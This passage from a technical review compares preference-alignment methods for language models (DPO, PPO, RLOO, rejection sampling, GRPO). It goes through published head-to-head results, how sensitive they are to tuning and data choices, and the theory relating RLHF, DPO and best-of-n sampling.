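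In the invented example, the eight leads have a variance of 5.25. The learning rate has a main effect of 4 and a total effect of 5, which are 76% and 95% of that variance. The judge's prompt accounts for 5% on either measure. β is the interesting case, with a main effect of exactly zero and a total effect of 1, or 19%. A small β adds two points to A's lead when the learning rate is high and takes two points away when it is low, so the average over learning rates shows nothing. A team that reported only average effects would conclude that β doesn't matter. (The total effects add up to more than 100% because an interaction counts towards both of the decisions involved.)

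Many analysts have instead fitted a regression to the results, with the decisions as predictors, and used the coefficients to judge each decision's importance. Rewolinski and colleagues show that this can mislead. A linear regression explained 82% of the variance in a version of the fertility multiverse but only 49% in the hurricane one. They also built a test case with three yes-or-no decisions, two of which mattered only in combination. Switching either of those two always changed the accuracy by 5 points, while switching the third always changed it by 4. Linear regression and the standard importance scores from random forests all ranked the third decision first. In the real fertility multiverse, the total effects calculated with DECIDE were almost equal for the classification of relationships and the definition of fertility. The main effect made up 88% of the total for relationships and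 64% for fertility, so the effect of the fertility definition depended more on the other choices.

Linde and colleagues address the same problem with a visual method called IPMAN. It repeatedly splits the specifications into two groups so that the estimates within each group are as similar as possible, then removes the splits that explain little. On a reduced hurricane multiverse of 144 specifications, the resulting tree isolates the one combination of four options that consistently gives negative estimates. An ordinary specification curve also contains this information, but readers would have to search for it among hundreds of dots. The tree does not show whether the four options are sensible, which remains a matter of judgement.

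Rewolinski and colleagues argue against using a statistical model as a stand-in for the multiverse, because a complete multiverse has no unobserved results to predict. That holds when each specification takes a second to run, but a study of alignment methods can usually train only a sample of its specifications and needs a model, such as the Gaussian process in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, to estimate the rest. The results from Rewolinski and colleagues are a reason to check how well such a model predicts unseen runs before using its importance scores. They also give rules for decisions that exist only in some branches, such as SimPO's margin γ. The analyst calculates such a decision's importance only over the specifications where it applies, and reports what share of the multiverse those specifications make up.

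## Head-to-head experiments that report a gap

At the start of 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, but OpenAI and Anthropic had used PPO for ChatGPT and Claude. Three studies from that year compared the methods directly, and many later claims that one beats the other go back to them. The studies used models with roughly 7 to 34 billion parameters from the Llama, Pythia and Code Llama families. These models were long out of date by the end of 2026, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to current ones.

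### A stronger version of PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO did badly in academic comparisons because few teams ran it well. They tested it against DPO on two dialogue datasets and two collections of programming problems. On the better-known dialogue dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 human comparisons of an assistant's replies, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with each method. GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to 100 test prompts and preferred PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. Human judges split almost the same way (45, 29 and 26), although they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the individual comparisons.

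The test used only 100 prompts, and if the two models were equally good, 72 decided comparisons would still split at least as unevenly as 42 to 30 about one time in five. But an outside reward model, which neither method had trained on, also scored PPO's answers higher, with an average of 0.718 compared with 0.611 for DPO's and 0.532 for the fine-tuned model that both started from.

Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for both methods, but most other settings differed. They trained DPO for two epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, tried several batch sizes, and reported the best result. For PPO, they trained for five epochs at $10^{-5}$ and used validation data to choose the best checkpoint. They report no search over learning rates for either method.

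They put most of their tuning effort into PPO and found three changes that mattered. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the "better or worse than expected" signals within each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The second is a larger batch. The third updates the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the weights of the model in training, so that the KL penalty does not hold that model to its starting point. The table shows the results as they added the changes one after another. The dialogue column gives the outside reward model's score for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The other columns are for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, and give the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five generated programs.

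| Training | Dialogue | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

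Iterative DPO samples new answers from the model, labels them, trains on the resulting pairs and repeats. On APPS, both the labels and PPO's reward came from running the programs against the same test cases, so this part of the study involves no human preferences.

A team that used the basic version of PPO would have reported that iterative DPO was 16 points ahead on the introductory problems, but with all three changes PPO is 10 points ahead. On dialogue, the basic version already beat DPO, and the changes added only 0.012. Whether PPO's implementation details matter therefore depends on the task, and a team that tested them only on dialogue would have concluded that they matter little.

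The largest gap in the paper comes from CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the fine-tuned starting model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The DPO model had started to write meaningless code after one epoch, so its score of zero reflects a failed run and is weak evidence of what DPO could do at a lower learning rate. On APPS with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored slightly below the fine-tuned starting model at every level of difficulty.

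Xu and colleagues also varied β and the data, which makes their appendix a small multiverse analysis. PPO stayed ahead in every variation, but the size of its lead changed. On HH-RLHF, its lead in reward was 0.111 at β = 0.05, 0.107 at the default β = 0.1 and 0.032 at β = 0.2. Doubling β from the default thus removed 70% of the lead, almost entirely because PPO got worse. On APPS, with the 13-billion-parameter model, the lead stayed between 1.5 and 3.1 points over the same range of β. Training both methods on only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF reduced the lead from 0.103 to 0.058.

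Changes to the second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, did. It has more than 30,000 expert comparisons, with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues labeled the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. The table shows the percentage of safe answers after training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Starting checkpoint and data | PPO | DPO | Gap |
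|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 99.5 | 55.4 | +44.1 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe answers from SafeRLHF | 99.6 | 71.8 | +27.8 |
| Without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 92.6 | 80.8 | +11.8 |
| Also without pairs in which both answers are safe | 94.9 | 95.8 | −0.9 |

In the last row DPO is also ahead on helpfulness. Once the data contained only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, the reward model learned only about safety, and PPO trained the language model to refuse many questions. The last two rows don't compare the methods fairly, because the PPO runs on filtered data seem to have started from the first checkpoint and the DPO runs from the second. The paper's main comparison on this dataset has a similar problem. Its figures of 99.5% for PPO and 95.8% for DPO match PPO's run on the full data and DPO's run on the filtered data.

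### The same data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, matched the data more strictly. They started from Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets. DPO learned directly from the pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and sampled its answers to the same prompts. Each dataset had 60,908 pairs except Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465. The score is an average over six skill categories covering 11 benchmarks.

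Ivison and colleagues also tuned DPO and PPO more evenly than the other 2024 studies did. In pilot runs on two of the datasets, they tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four values of β, several batch arrangements and up to three epochs for PPO. They then used one recipe per method for all five datasets. DPO used β = 0.01, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and three epochs, while PPO used β = 0.05, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and one epoch. They also kept the starting checkpoint and model size the same throughout.

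PPO had the higher average on every dataset. The table gives PPO's lead over DPO in points, so a negative number means DPO did better.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
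| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average gain of 0.7 points is significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. A paired t-test on the five averages gives t = 3.0 and p = 0.04, consistent with their report. A sign-flip test on the same averages gives p of about 0.06, the smallest value it can produce with five datasets. This is reasonable but limited evidence that PPO was better in this setting.

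The gains in each category vary more across datasets than the bottom row shows. Nearly all of the safety gain comes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe and PPO did so to a smaller extent. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores are within a point of each other. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar. Only the coding gain has the same sign on all five datasets.

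The result depends heavily on which benchmarks are averaged. Without safety, PPO's mean lead would fall by half, to about 0.35 points, DPO would lead by 0.9 points on Chatbot Arena, and the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.4. Ivison and colleagues had good reason to include safety, but another team could just as reasonably have reported it separately.

They also noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their reasoning step by step on math problems, even without examples to copy. This might explain some of the reasoning gain. If so, part of the gap is a difference in answer format that a different prompt might reduce.

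A lead of 0.7 points is small next to the effect of the data. With DPO alone, Ivison and colleagues tried 14 preference datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 for a later release of Chatbot Arena to 61.0 for UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4. The model scored 56.8 before any preference training, so some datasets made it worse. Each answer in UltraFeedback has an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred answer by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as the lead from the choice of method.

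A larger reward model improved the average after PPO training by less than its ability to pick good answers would suggest. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. When each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the starting model, the average on a subset of the benchmarks was 56.9 with the smaller one and 61.1 with the larger. After PPO training, the average on the full set rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. They had also lowered β for the larger reward model, so the 0.6-point gain reflects both changes.

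PPO on UltraFeedback averages 62.2 in the paper's main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix that describes the same setup. This 0.5-point difference is close to the mean gap between the methods, so noise may account for that gap.

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same settings. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an eight-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But when they kept the larger reward model and added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training, its average fell to 58.9, 5.2 points below DPO, and its reasoning score dropped by about 20 points. The same change of prompts had lowered the average by only 0.4 with the older model. The drop may reflect one failed run or an interaction between two choice points, the model and the prompts, and only more runs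 could distinguish these explanations.

PPO led, but it took much longer to train. On UltraFeedback, it took three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. A team with a fixed amount of computing could have tried many more DPO settings in that time, so giving each method the same number of trials gives PPO more computing time.

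### Simpler reinforcement learning, and a defeat for PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues introduced RLOO to language model training in a comparison that covers the widest range of methods of the three. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit posts that Rafailov and colleagues had used, and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared answers to 1,000 test prompts with a reference answer from the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent, where $k$ is the number of answers sampled per prompt.

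| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Pythia | HH-RLHF, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, $k=2$ | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE with a baseline samples one answer per prompt and compares its reward with the average of all rewards so far in training. It beat PPO in all three columns, which supports the paper's argument that PPO's extra components are unnecessary. RLOO with $k=4$ did better still, beating DPO by 11.3, 4.7 and 2.2 points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two such win rates is about 2 points if the comparisons are treated as independent. RLOO's lead over DPO on TL;DR is well beyond this, but its leads over DPO and RAFT with Llama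 are not.

On HH-RLHF, DPO beats PPO by 9.8 points with Pythia and by 29.9 with Llama, whereas Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead on the same dataset with a similar model. Answer length may partly explain the disagreement. In the Llama runs, answers averaged 16.5 tokens for PPO, about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and a 16-token answer will rarely win that comparison.

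The judge's bias towards longer answers can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also got a lower reward on test prompts than every other reward-based method that Ahmadian and colleagues plotted, even though it was trained to maximise that reward. Their PPO runs therefore optimised poorly, and the 29.9 points probably reflect that failure more than any general weakness of PPO. The cause isn't clear. Both teams used β = 0.1 on this dataset, but Xu and colleagues ran PPO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which Ahmadian and colleagues also tried before settling on $10^{-6}$. The teams' code, batch sizes and base models differed too.

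Tuning was uneven in this study as well. It tried three learning rates each for RLOO and RAFT, and two for PPO. The paper mentions no search for DPO, which ran at the same $10^{-6}$ as the rest. It also reports each method at the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which suits methods trained on that reward. The main results use a single penalty coefficient β per task (0.03 for TL;DR and 0.1 for HH-RLHF), so the win rates can't show whether the methods would rank the same at another β.

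### Rejection sampling

Of the three families, rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the fewest direct comparisons. Ahmadian and colleagues' table is the only one in this group of studies that sets it against DPO on human preference data, and its result depends on how many answers the method samples. With four answers per prompt, RAFT beats DPO in all three columns. With two, it wins on TL;DR and loses by 1.3 and 3.5 points on HH-RLHF. (The 3,500-run Google study by Spangher and colleagues also includes a rejection-sampling method, but its DPO was online.)

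Dong and colleagues compared RAFT only with PPO in the paper that introduced it. They used the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the HH-RLHF dataset, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. On held-out prompts, RAFT reached an average reward of 2.29 when sampling 32 answers per prompt, compared with 2.08 for the PPO run they chose as their main baseline and 0.77 for the fine-tuned starting model. On 100 prompts, RAFT beat that PPO model by 65 to 32 with GPT-4 as the judge and by 66 to 14 with human judges.

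Two other results in the same paper weaken the claim. A second PPO model, with β = 0.05 instead of 0.1, had a reward of about 2.16, slightly above the 2.14 that RAFT reached at the same temperature with only eight answers sampled per prompt. Human judges preferred RAFT with 32 answers to this second PPO model by only 44 to 32, although GPT-4 preferred RAFT by 69 to 28, a slightly larger win than before. PPO's β, RAFT's $K$ and the judge all affect the size of the gap, and changing the first two can reverse the gap in reward.

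Another difference is that RAFT updated all the weights, while PPO used low-rank training because four models would not otherwise fit in memory. Dong and colleagues tried three values of β and two learning rates for PPO. For RAFT they fixed the learning rate and varied $K$, the temperature and the optional KL penalty. The comparison is fair for a team with the same eight graphics cards, which could not have updated all the weights with PPO either, but as a test of the algorithms it favours RAFT to an unknown degree.

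They also added random noise to the reward and found that PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT was more stable. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT with RLOO in a similar test and found RAFT more fragile, particularly under heavy noise. These results can both be right, since RAFT may tolerate noise better than PPO and worse than RLOO. Anyone who calls rejection sampling "robust" therefore needs to say which method they are comparing it with.

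In a well-known large-scale use of rejection sampling, Meta's team (Touvron and colleagues, 2023, in *Llama 2*) combined it with PPO rather than testing one against the other. The team trained the first four preference-tuned versions of its chat model with rejection sampling alone. For the fifth, it applied PPO to a model that had already been through rejection sampling. Comparing that model before and after PPO can show what PPO adds to rejection sampling, but not which method would do better from the same starting point. A comparison of one method against another also leaves out the option of combining them.

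*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent comparison, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on a large collection of mathematical problems. It rewarded correct final answers, so it used no preference data and had no reward model whose mistakes a method could exploit. Its results may not hold for training on preferences, where one answer is often only somewhat better than another.

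Xiong and colleagues tested both ordinary RAFT and RAFT++, a version that adds two techniques from PPO. RAFT++ reweights old samples to account for how the model has changed since generating them, and it clips large updates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three benchmarks and 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.9 | 29.4 |
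| REINFORCE | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| RAFT++ | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| RAFT | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | – |

GRPO scores highest with both models, but it beats RAFT++ by only 1.4 and 1.9 points. Ordinary RAFT trails PPO while RAFT++ is slightly ahead of PPO, so two implementation details within one family of methods are enough to reverse its ranking against another. The base model also matters, since REINFORCE is level with RAFT++ on Qwen but 4.1 points behind it on Llama.

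Reweighting and clipping only worked together in RAFT++. With reweighting alone, the method did worse than ordinary RAFT. This contradicts Ahmadian and colleagues' view that clipping is unnecessary because it rarely takes effect. Xiong and colleagues suggest that an unclipped update does serious damage in those rare cases.

The length of training also affects the ranking. RAFT++, a rejection sampling method, learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds of sampling, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Because RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, the model's outputs quickly became less varied, which left it fewer new solutions to learn from. A team that stopped after 100 rounds might have reported that rejection sampling was the better method.

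Xiong and colleagues then looked for the source of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE. REINFORCE improved most when they removed problems that the model had answered wrongly every time. GRPO drops these problems automatically, because equal rewards within a group leave nothing to learn from. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, the more visible difference in the formula, had little effect. Part of the apparent gap between the algorithms therefore comes from which problems they learn from, and a data filter can be used with either one.

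Most settings in this study, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, came from the recommended scripts for a public training library. RAFT and GRPO shared their settings and sampled four answers per problem, so the comparison between them is well matched. Iterative DPO ran in different code, so its last-place result is harder to interpret.

### The reported gaps side by side

The studies disagree even where they share a dataset. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues found PPO clearly ahead of DPO, Ivison and colleagues found almost no difference, and Ahmadian and colleagues found DPO far ahead. On TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO about four points ahead of PPO, while Ahmadian and colleagues found it one point behind. The results for RLOO and GRPO are more consistent. They lead both DPO and rejection sampling wherever these studies compare them, but only two teams ran those comparisons.

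The winner is often the method that the team was promoting. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT, and Ahmadian and colleagues argued for RLOO, and in each case that method won. This need not reflect bias, since a team usually knows best how to run the method it has worked on most. Ivison and colleagues had no method to promote, tuned both methods, and found a gap of less than one point. The gap may be small partly because they averaged over many benchmarks, and such an average tends to move less than a win rate.

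None of the results tables reports variation across training seeds, so readers can't tell how many of the smaller gaps would reappear if the same runs were repeated. Most of the comparisons with DPO also don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of fresh samples, which may explain part of the gap.

In the table below, a positive number means the method named first did better. The scores are in different units, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.

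| Comparison | Study | Model and data | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO − DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | TL;DR | Win rate | about −4 |
| PPO − DPO | Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia, TL;DR | Win rate | +1.0 |
| PPO − DPO | Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia and Llama, HH-RLHF | Win rate | −9.8 and −29.9 |
| PPO − DPO | Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, HH-RLHF | Wins minus losses in 100 comparisons | +12 |
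| PPO − DPO | Xu and colleagues | Llama 2, SafeRLHF | Percentage of safe answers | +44.1 to −0.9, depending on checkpoint and data |
| PPO − DPO | Xu and colleagues | Code Llama, CodeContest | Percentage of problems solved | +22.4 |
| PPO − DPO | Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2, five datasets | Benchmark average | +0.1 to +1.2 |
| PPO − DPO | Ivison and colleagues | Llama 3, UltraFeedback | Benchmark average | +0.8 and +1.7; −5.2 with added prompts |
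| RLOO ($k=4$) − DPO | Ahmadian and colleagues | Three settings | Win rate | +2.2 to +11.3 |
| RAFT − DPO | Ahmadian and colleagues | Three settings | Win rate | +1.4 to +6.6 with $k=4$; −3.5 to +5.5 with $k=2$ |
| RAFT − PPO | Dong and colleagues | Llama, HH-RLHF | Average reward | +0.22 with $K=32$; about −0.02 with $K=8$ and a lower β for PPO |
| RAFT ($k=4$) − PPO | Ahmadian and colleagues | Three settings | Win rate | +5.6 to +31.3 |
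| RAFT − PPO | Xiong and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, mathematics | Accuracy | −1.9 and −0.7; +0.7 and +0.5 for RAFT++ |
| RAFT − RLOO ($k=4$) | Ahmadian and colleagues | Three settings | Win rate | −4.7 to −0.8 |
| RAFT − GRPO | Xiong and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, mathematics | Accuracy | −4.0 and −3.1; −1.4 and −1.9 for RAFT++ |

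## When the methods should agree in theory, and tests of fresh sampling

Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO lead to the same model, so the difference between their losses should not matter. A real gap can arise when one of these conditions fails. Several teams have tested one of these conditions directly by keeping the loss fixed and changing only the source of the training answers.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

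Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, taken here for a single prompt $x$, a reward $r$ and any model $\pi$. The first step is to find the model that maximises it. Define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

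The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

A toy problem in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. A prompt has four possible answers, here called A to D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 10%, 10% and 30%, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 55%, 18%, 7% and 20%. With β = 0.05, it gives B more than 99.9%.

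The second step turns the formula around to express the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For text, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. The third step removes it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Let $h^*(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ and under the reference model. The probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ becomes

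$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_w)-h^*(y_l)]\big)$$

If we replace $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and fit it to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood, we get the DPO loss. In the toy problem with β = 1, the log ratios for B and A are 0.60 and 0.10. Their difference is 0.5, which equals the difference between the two rewards.

### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation allows $\pi$ to be any distribution. Real networks are more limited, and RLHF and DPO use different networks to fit the preferences. RLHF uses a reward model that outputs a single number, while DPO's implicit reward is a ratio of two language models' probabilities. If neither can represent the true reward exactly, they will make different errors. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on which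 network is too limited and how.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same preference data, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested how often each picked the preferred answer. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model did better in 52% of experiments, about what chance would give. On other datasets it did better in 95%, by 3 percentage points on average and at most 7. They also used each reward to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO. The explicit reward led to a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, and the implicit reward to 11.1%. The gap from this source should therefore be small on familiar prompts and larger on unfamiliar ones.

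The equivalence also requires unlimited data. Shi and colleagues construct a finite-sample case in which RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn a useful reward. The true reward in this case is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few features of the answer. RLHF's advantage there should shrink as the preference dataset grows.

Agreement also requires coverage, meaning that the data must include the kinds of answers the model might give. Suppose the data for the toy problem compare only A with D. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. A model that gives the worthless answer C 90% of the time, and splits the rest between A and D in the right ratio, has exactly the same loss as the optimum. RLHF would not settle on this model, because it samples C and applies the KL penalty. C is now nine times as likely as under the reference model, so the penalty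 is about 1.8 when β = 1, which is too large for any reward in the problem to offset.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) states this as a theorem, which Raheja and Pochhi restate. Let μ be the distribution that the training answers came from. Offline methods such as DPO need the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, over answers sampled from $\pi$, to stay below some bound for every possible model $\pi$. Online RLHF needs this only for the optimal model. The offline condition is extremely hard to meet. For a model that always gives one particular answer $y$, the average is $1/\mu(y\mid x)$, so the bound must be at least as large as this value for the rarest answer, which is astronomical when answers are hundreds of tokens long.

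Finally, both methods must reach their optimum. DPO has no separate KL penalty to hold the model back along the way. Write ρ for the difference between the two log ratios in the loss, before multiplying by β. Near the start of training,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log 2-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\rho+\tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2\rho^2$$

The middle term separates the two answers, and the squared term limits how far apart they get. Nguyen and colleagues show that the squared term pushes in the same direction as a true KL penalty when the answers are sampled from the model being trained. With offline answers, this holds only while the model is still close to the reference. In the toy problem, the two directions diverge quickly as β becomes small and can become opposed. Offline DPO should therefore fall furthest behind at low β or after long training. Xu and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF supports this only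 weakly. PPO's lead was larger at β = 0.05 than at 0.2, but mainly because PPO got worse at 0.2.

Incomplete optimisation can also hurt RLHF. This probably happened in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs, which ended with less reward than simpler algorithms achieved with the same reward model.

### The best of n samples

Rejection sampling aims for a different distribution from the start. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it exactly for a reward that gives no two answers the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. For $y$ to be the best of $n$ samples, all $n$ must score no higher than $y$, but they can't all score lower. Its probability is therefore

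$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

In the toy problem with $n=4$, answer B is the best of the four samples with probability $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. A has 63%, and C and D together have 3%. The KL divergence of this distribution from the reference model is 0.50 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The RLHF optimum with the same KL divergence, at β of about 0.33, gives B 44%, A 48%, and C and D together 8%. Its average reward is 0.68, the highest possible at that divergence, and the best of four comes close with 0.66.

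The two targets respond differently to the size of the reward. If A's reward rose from 0.5 to 0.99, the best-of-four distribution would stay the same, because the order of the answers would not change. In the RLHF optimum at the same β, B's share would fall from 44% to 17%, because A's reward would almost match B's and the reference model gives A a much higher probability. A gap between the two families can therefore depend on how far apart the reward model's scores are.

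Papers often state the distance of best-of-$n$ from the reference model as

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.386 − 0.75 ≈ 0.64 nats for $n=4$ and 2.773 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84 nats for $n=16$. Beirami and colleagues prove that the expression is an upper bound on the distance. It is accurate when every individual answer is improbable, as with long free text. In the toy problem it gives 0.64 nats, while the true distance is 0.50. With two equally likely answers, the true distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. If the model is already right half the time, the same limit applies to a maths reward that only marks answers right or wrong, because picking the best answer changes only the share of correct ones. Using the formula to match rejection sampling with RLHF at equal KL divergence would cause a large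 error in that case.

Other results suggest that the two targets are usually close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-$n$ approaches the RLHF optimum for long outputs if $n$ grows exponentially with length. The proof uses a simplified model of text in which tokens are independent, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the case where tokens depend on earlier ones. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate β for each $n$ under strong assumptions. This β falls slowly as $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$, and increases with the spread of rewards for the prompt, so a fixed $n$ corresponds to a different β on each prompt.

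Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to imitate these samples and then repeats the process. If the imitation were perfect, a second round would take the best of four samples from a model that already gives the best of four, which amounts to the best of 16. The upper bound on the distance would rise from 0.64 to 1.84 nats without any change in $K$. A multiverse analysis therefore needs to vary the number of rounds and $K$ together.

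These results predict that the gap between methods depends on coverage, sampling, β and the spread of rewards. In a multiverse analysis, the choice of method should therefore interact with these factors, and its average effect could be small even if it is large in particular settings.

### Changing only the source of the answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss throughout and trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on four preference datasets. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and labelled all the original pairs. The offline runs trained directly on those pairs. The online runs sampled new answers from the model being trained and labelled them with a smaller preference model, which had been trained on the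 original pairs.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Two differences between the setups favoured the offline runs, which strengthens the finding. Tang and colleagues tried up to three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths for the offline runs, but only one setting for the online runs. The online runs also had less accurate labels, because these came from the smaller preference model. However, the models were small even for 2024.

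Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. To test coverage, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on the same pairs in random order. Training on them in the original order would reproduce the online run exactly. In random order, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the datasets, while on Chatbot Arena the new model came close to the online result. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap. The model seems to need answers close to what it would write at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly outdated samples are good enough.

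Offline training on better answers, written by the final, strongest online model, still improved the starting model only slightly. DPO's derivation treats the language model as a classifier of preferences, but the models that classified preferences more accurately wrote worse answers. The offline models ranked 60 to 70% of the training pairs correctly, while the online models stayed below 50%. The gap in answer quality between online and offline training also persisted with a different kind of loss and with larger models.

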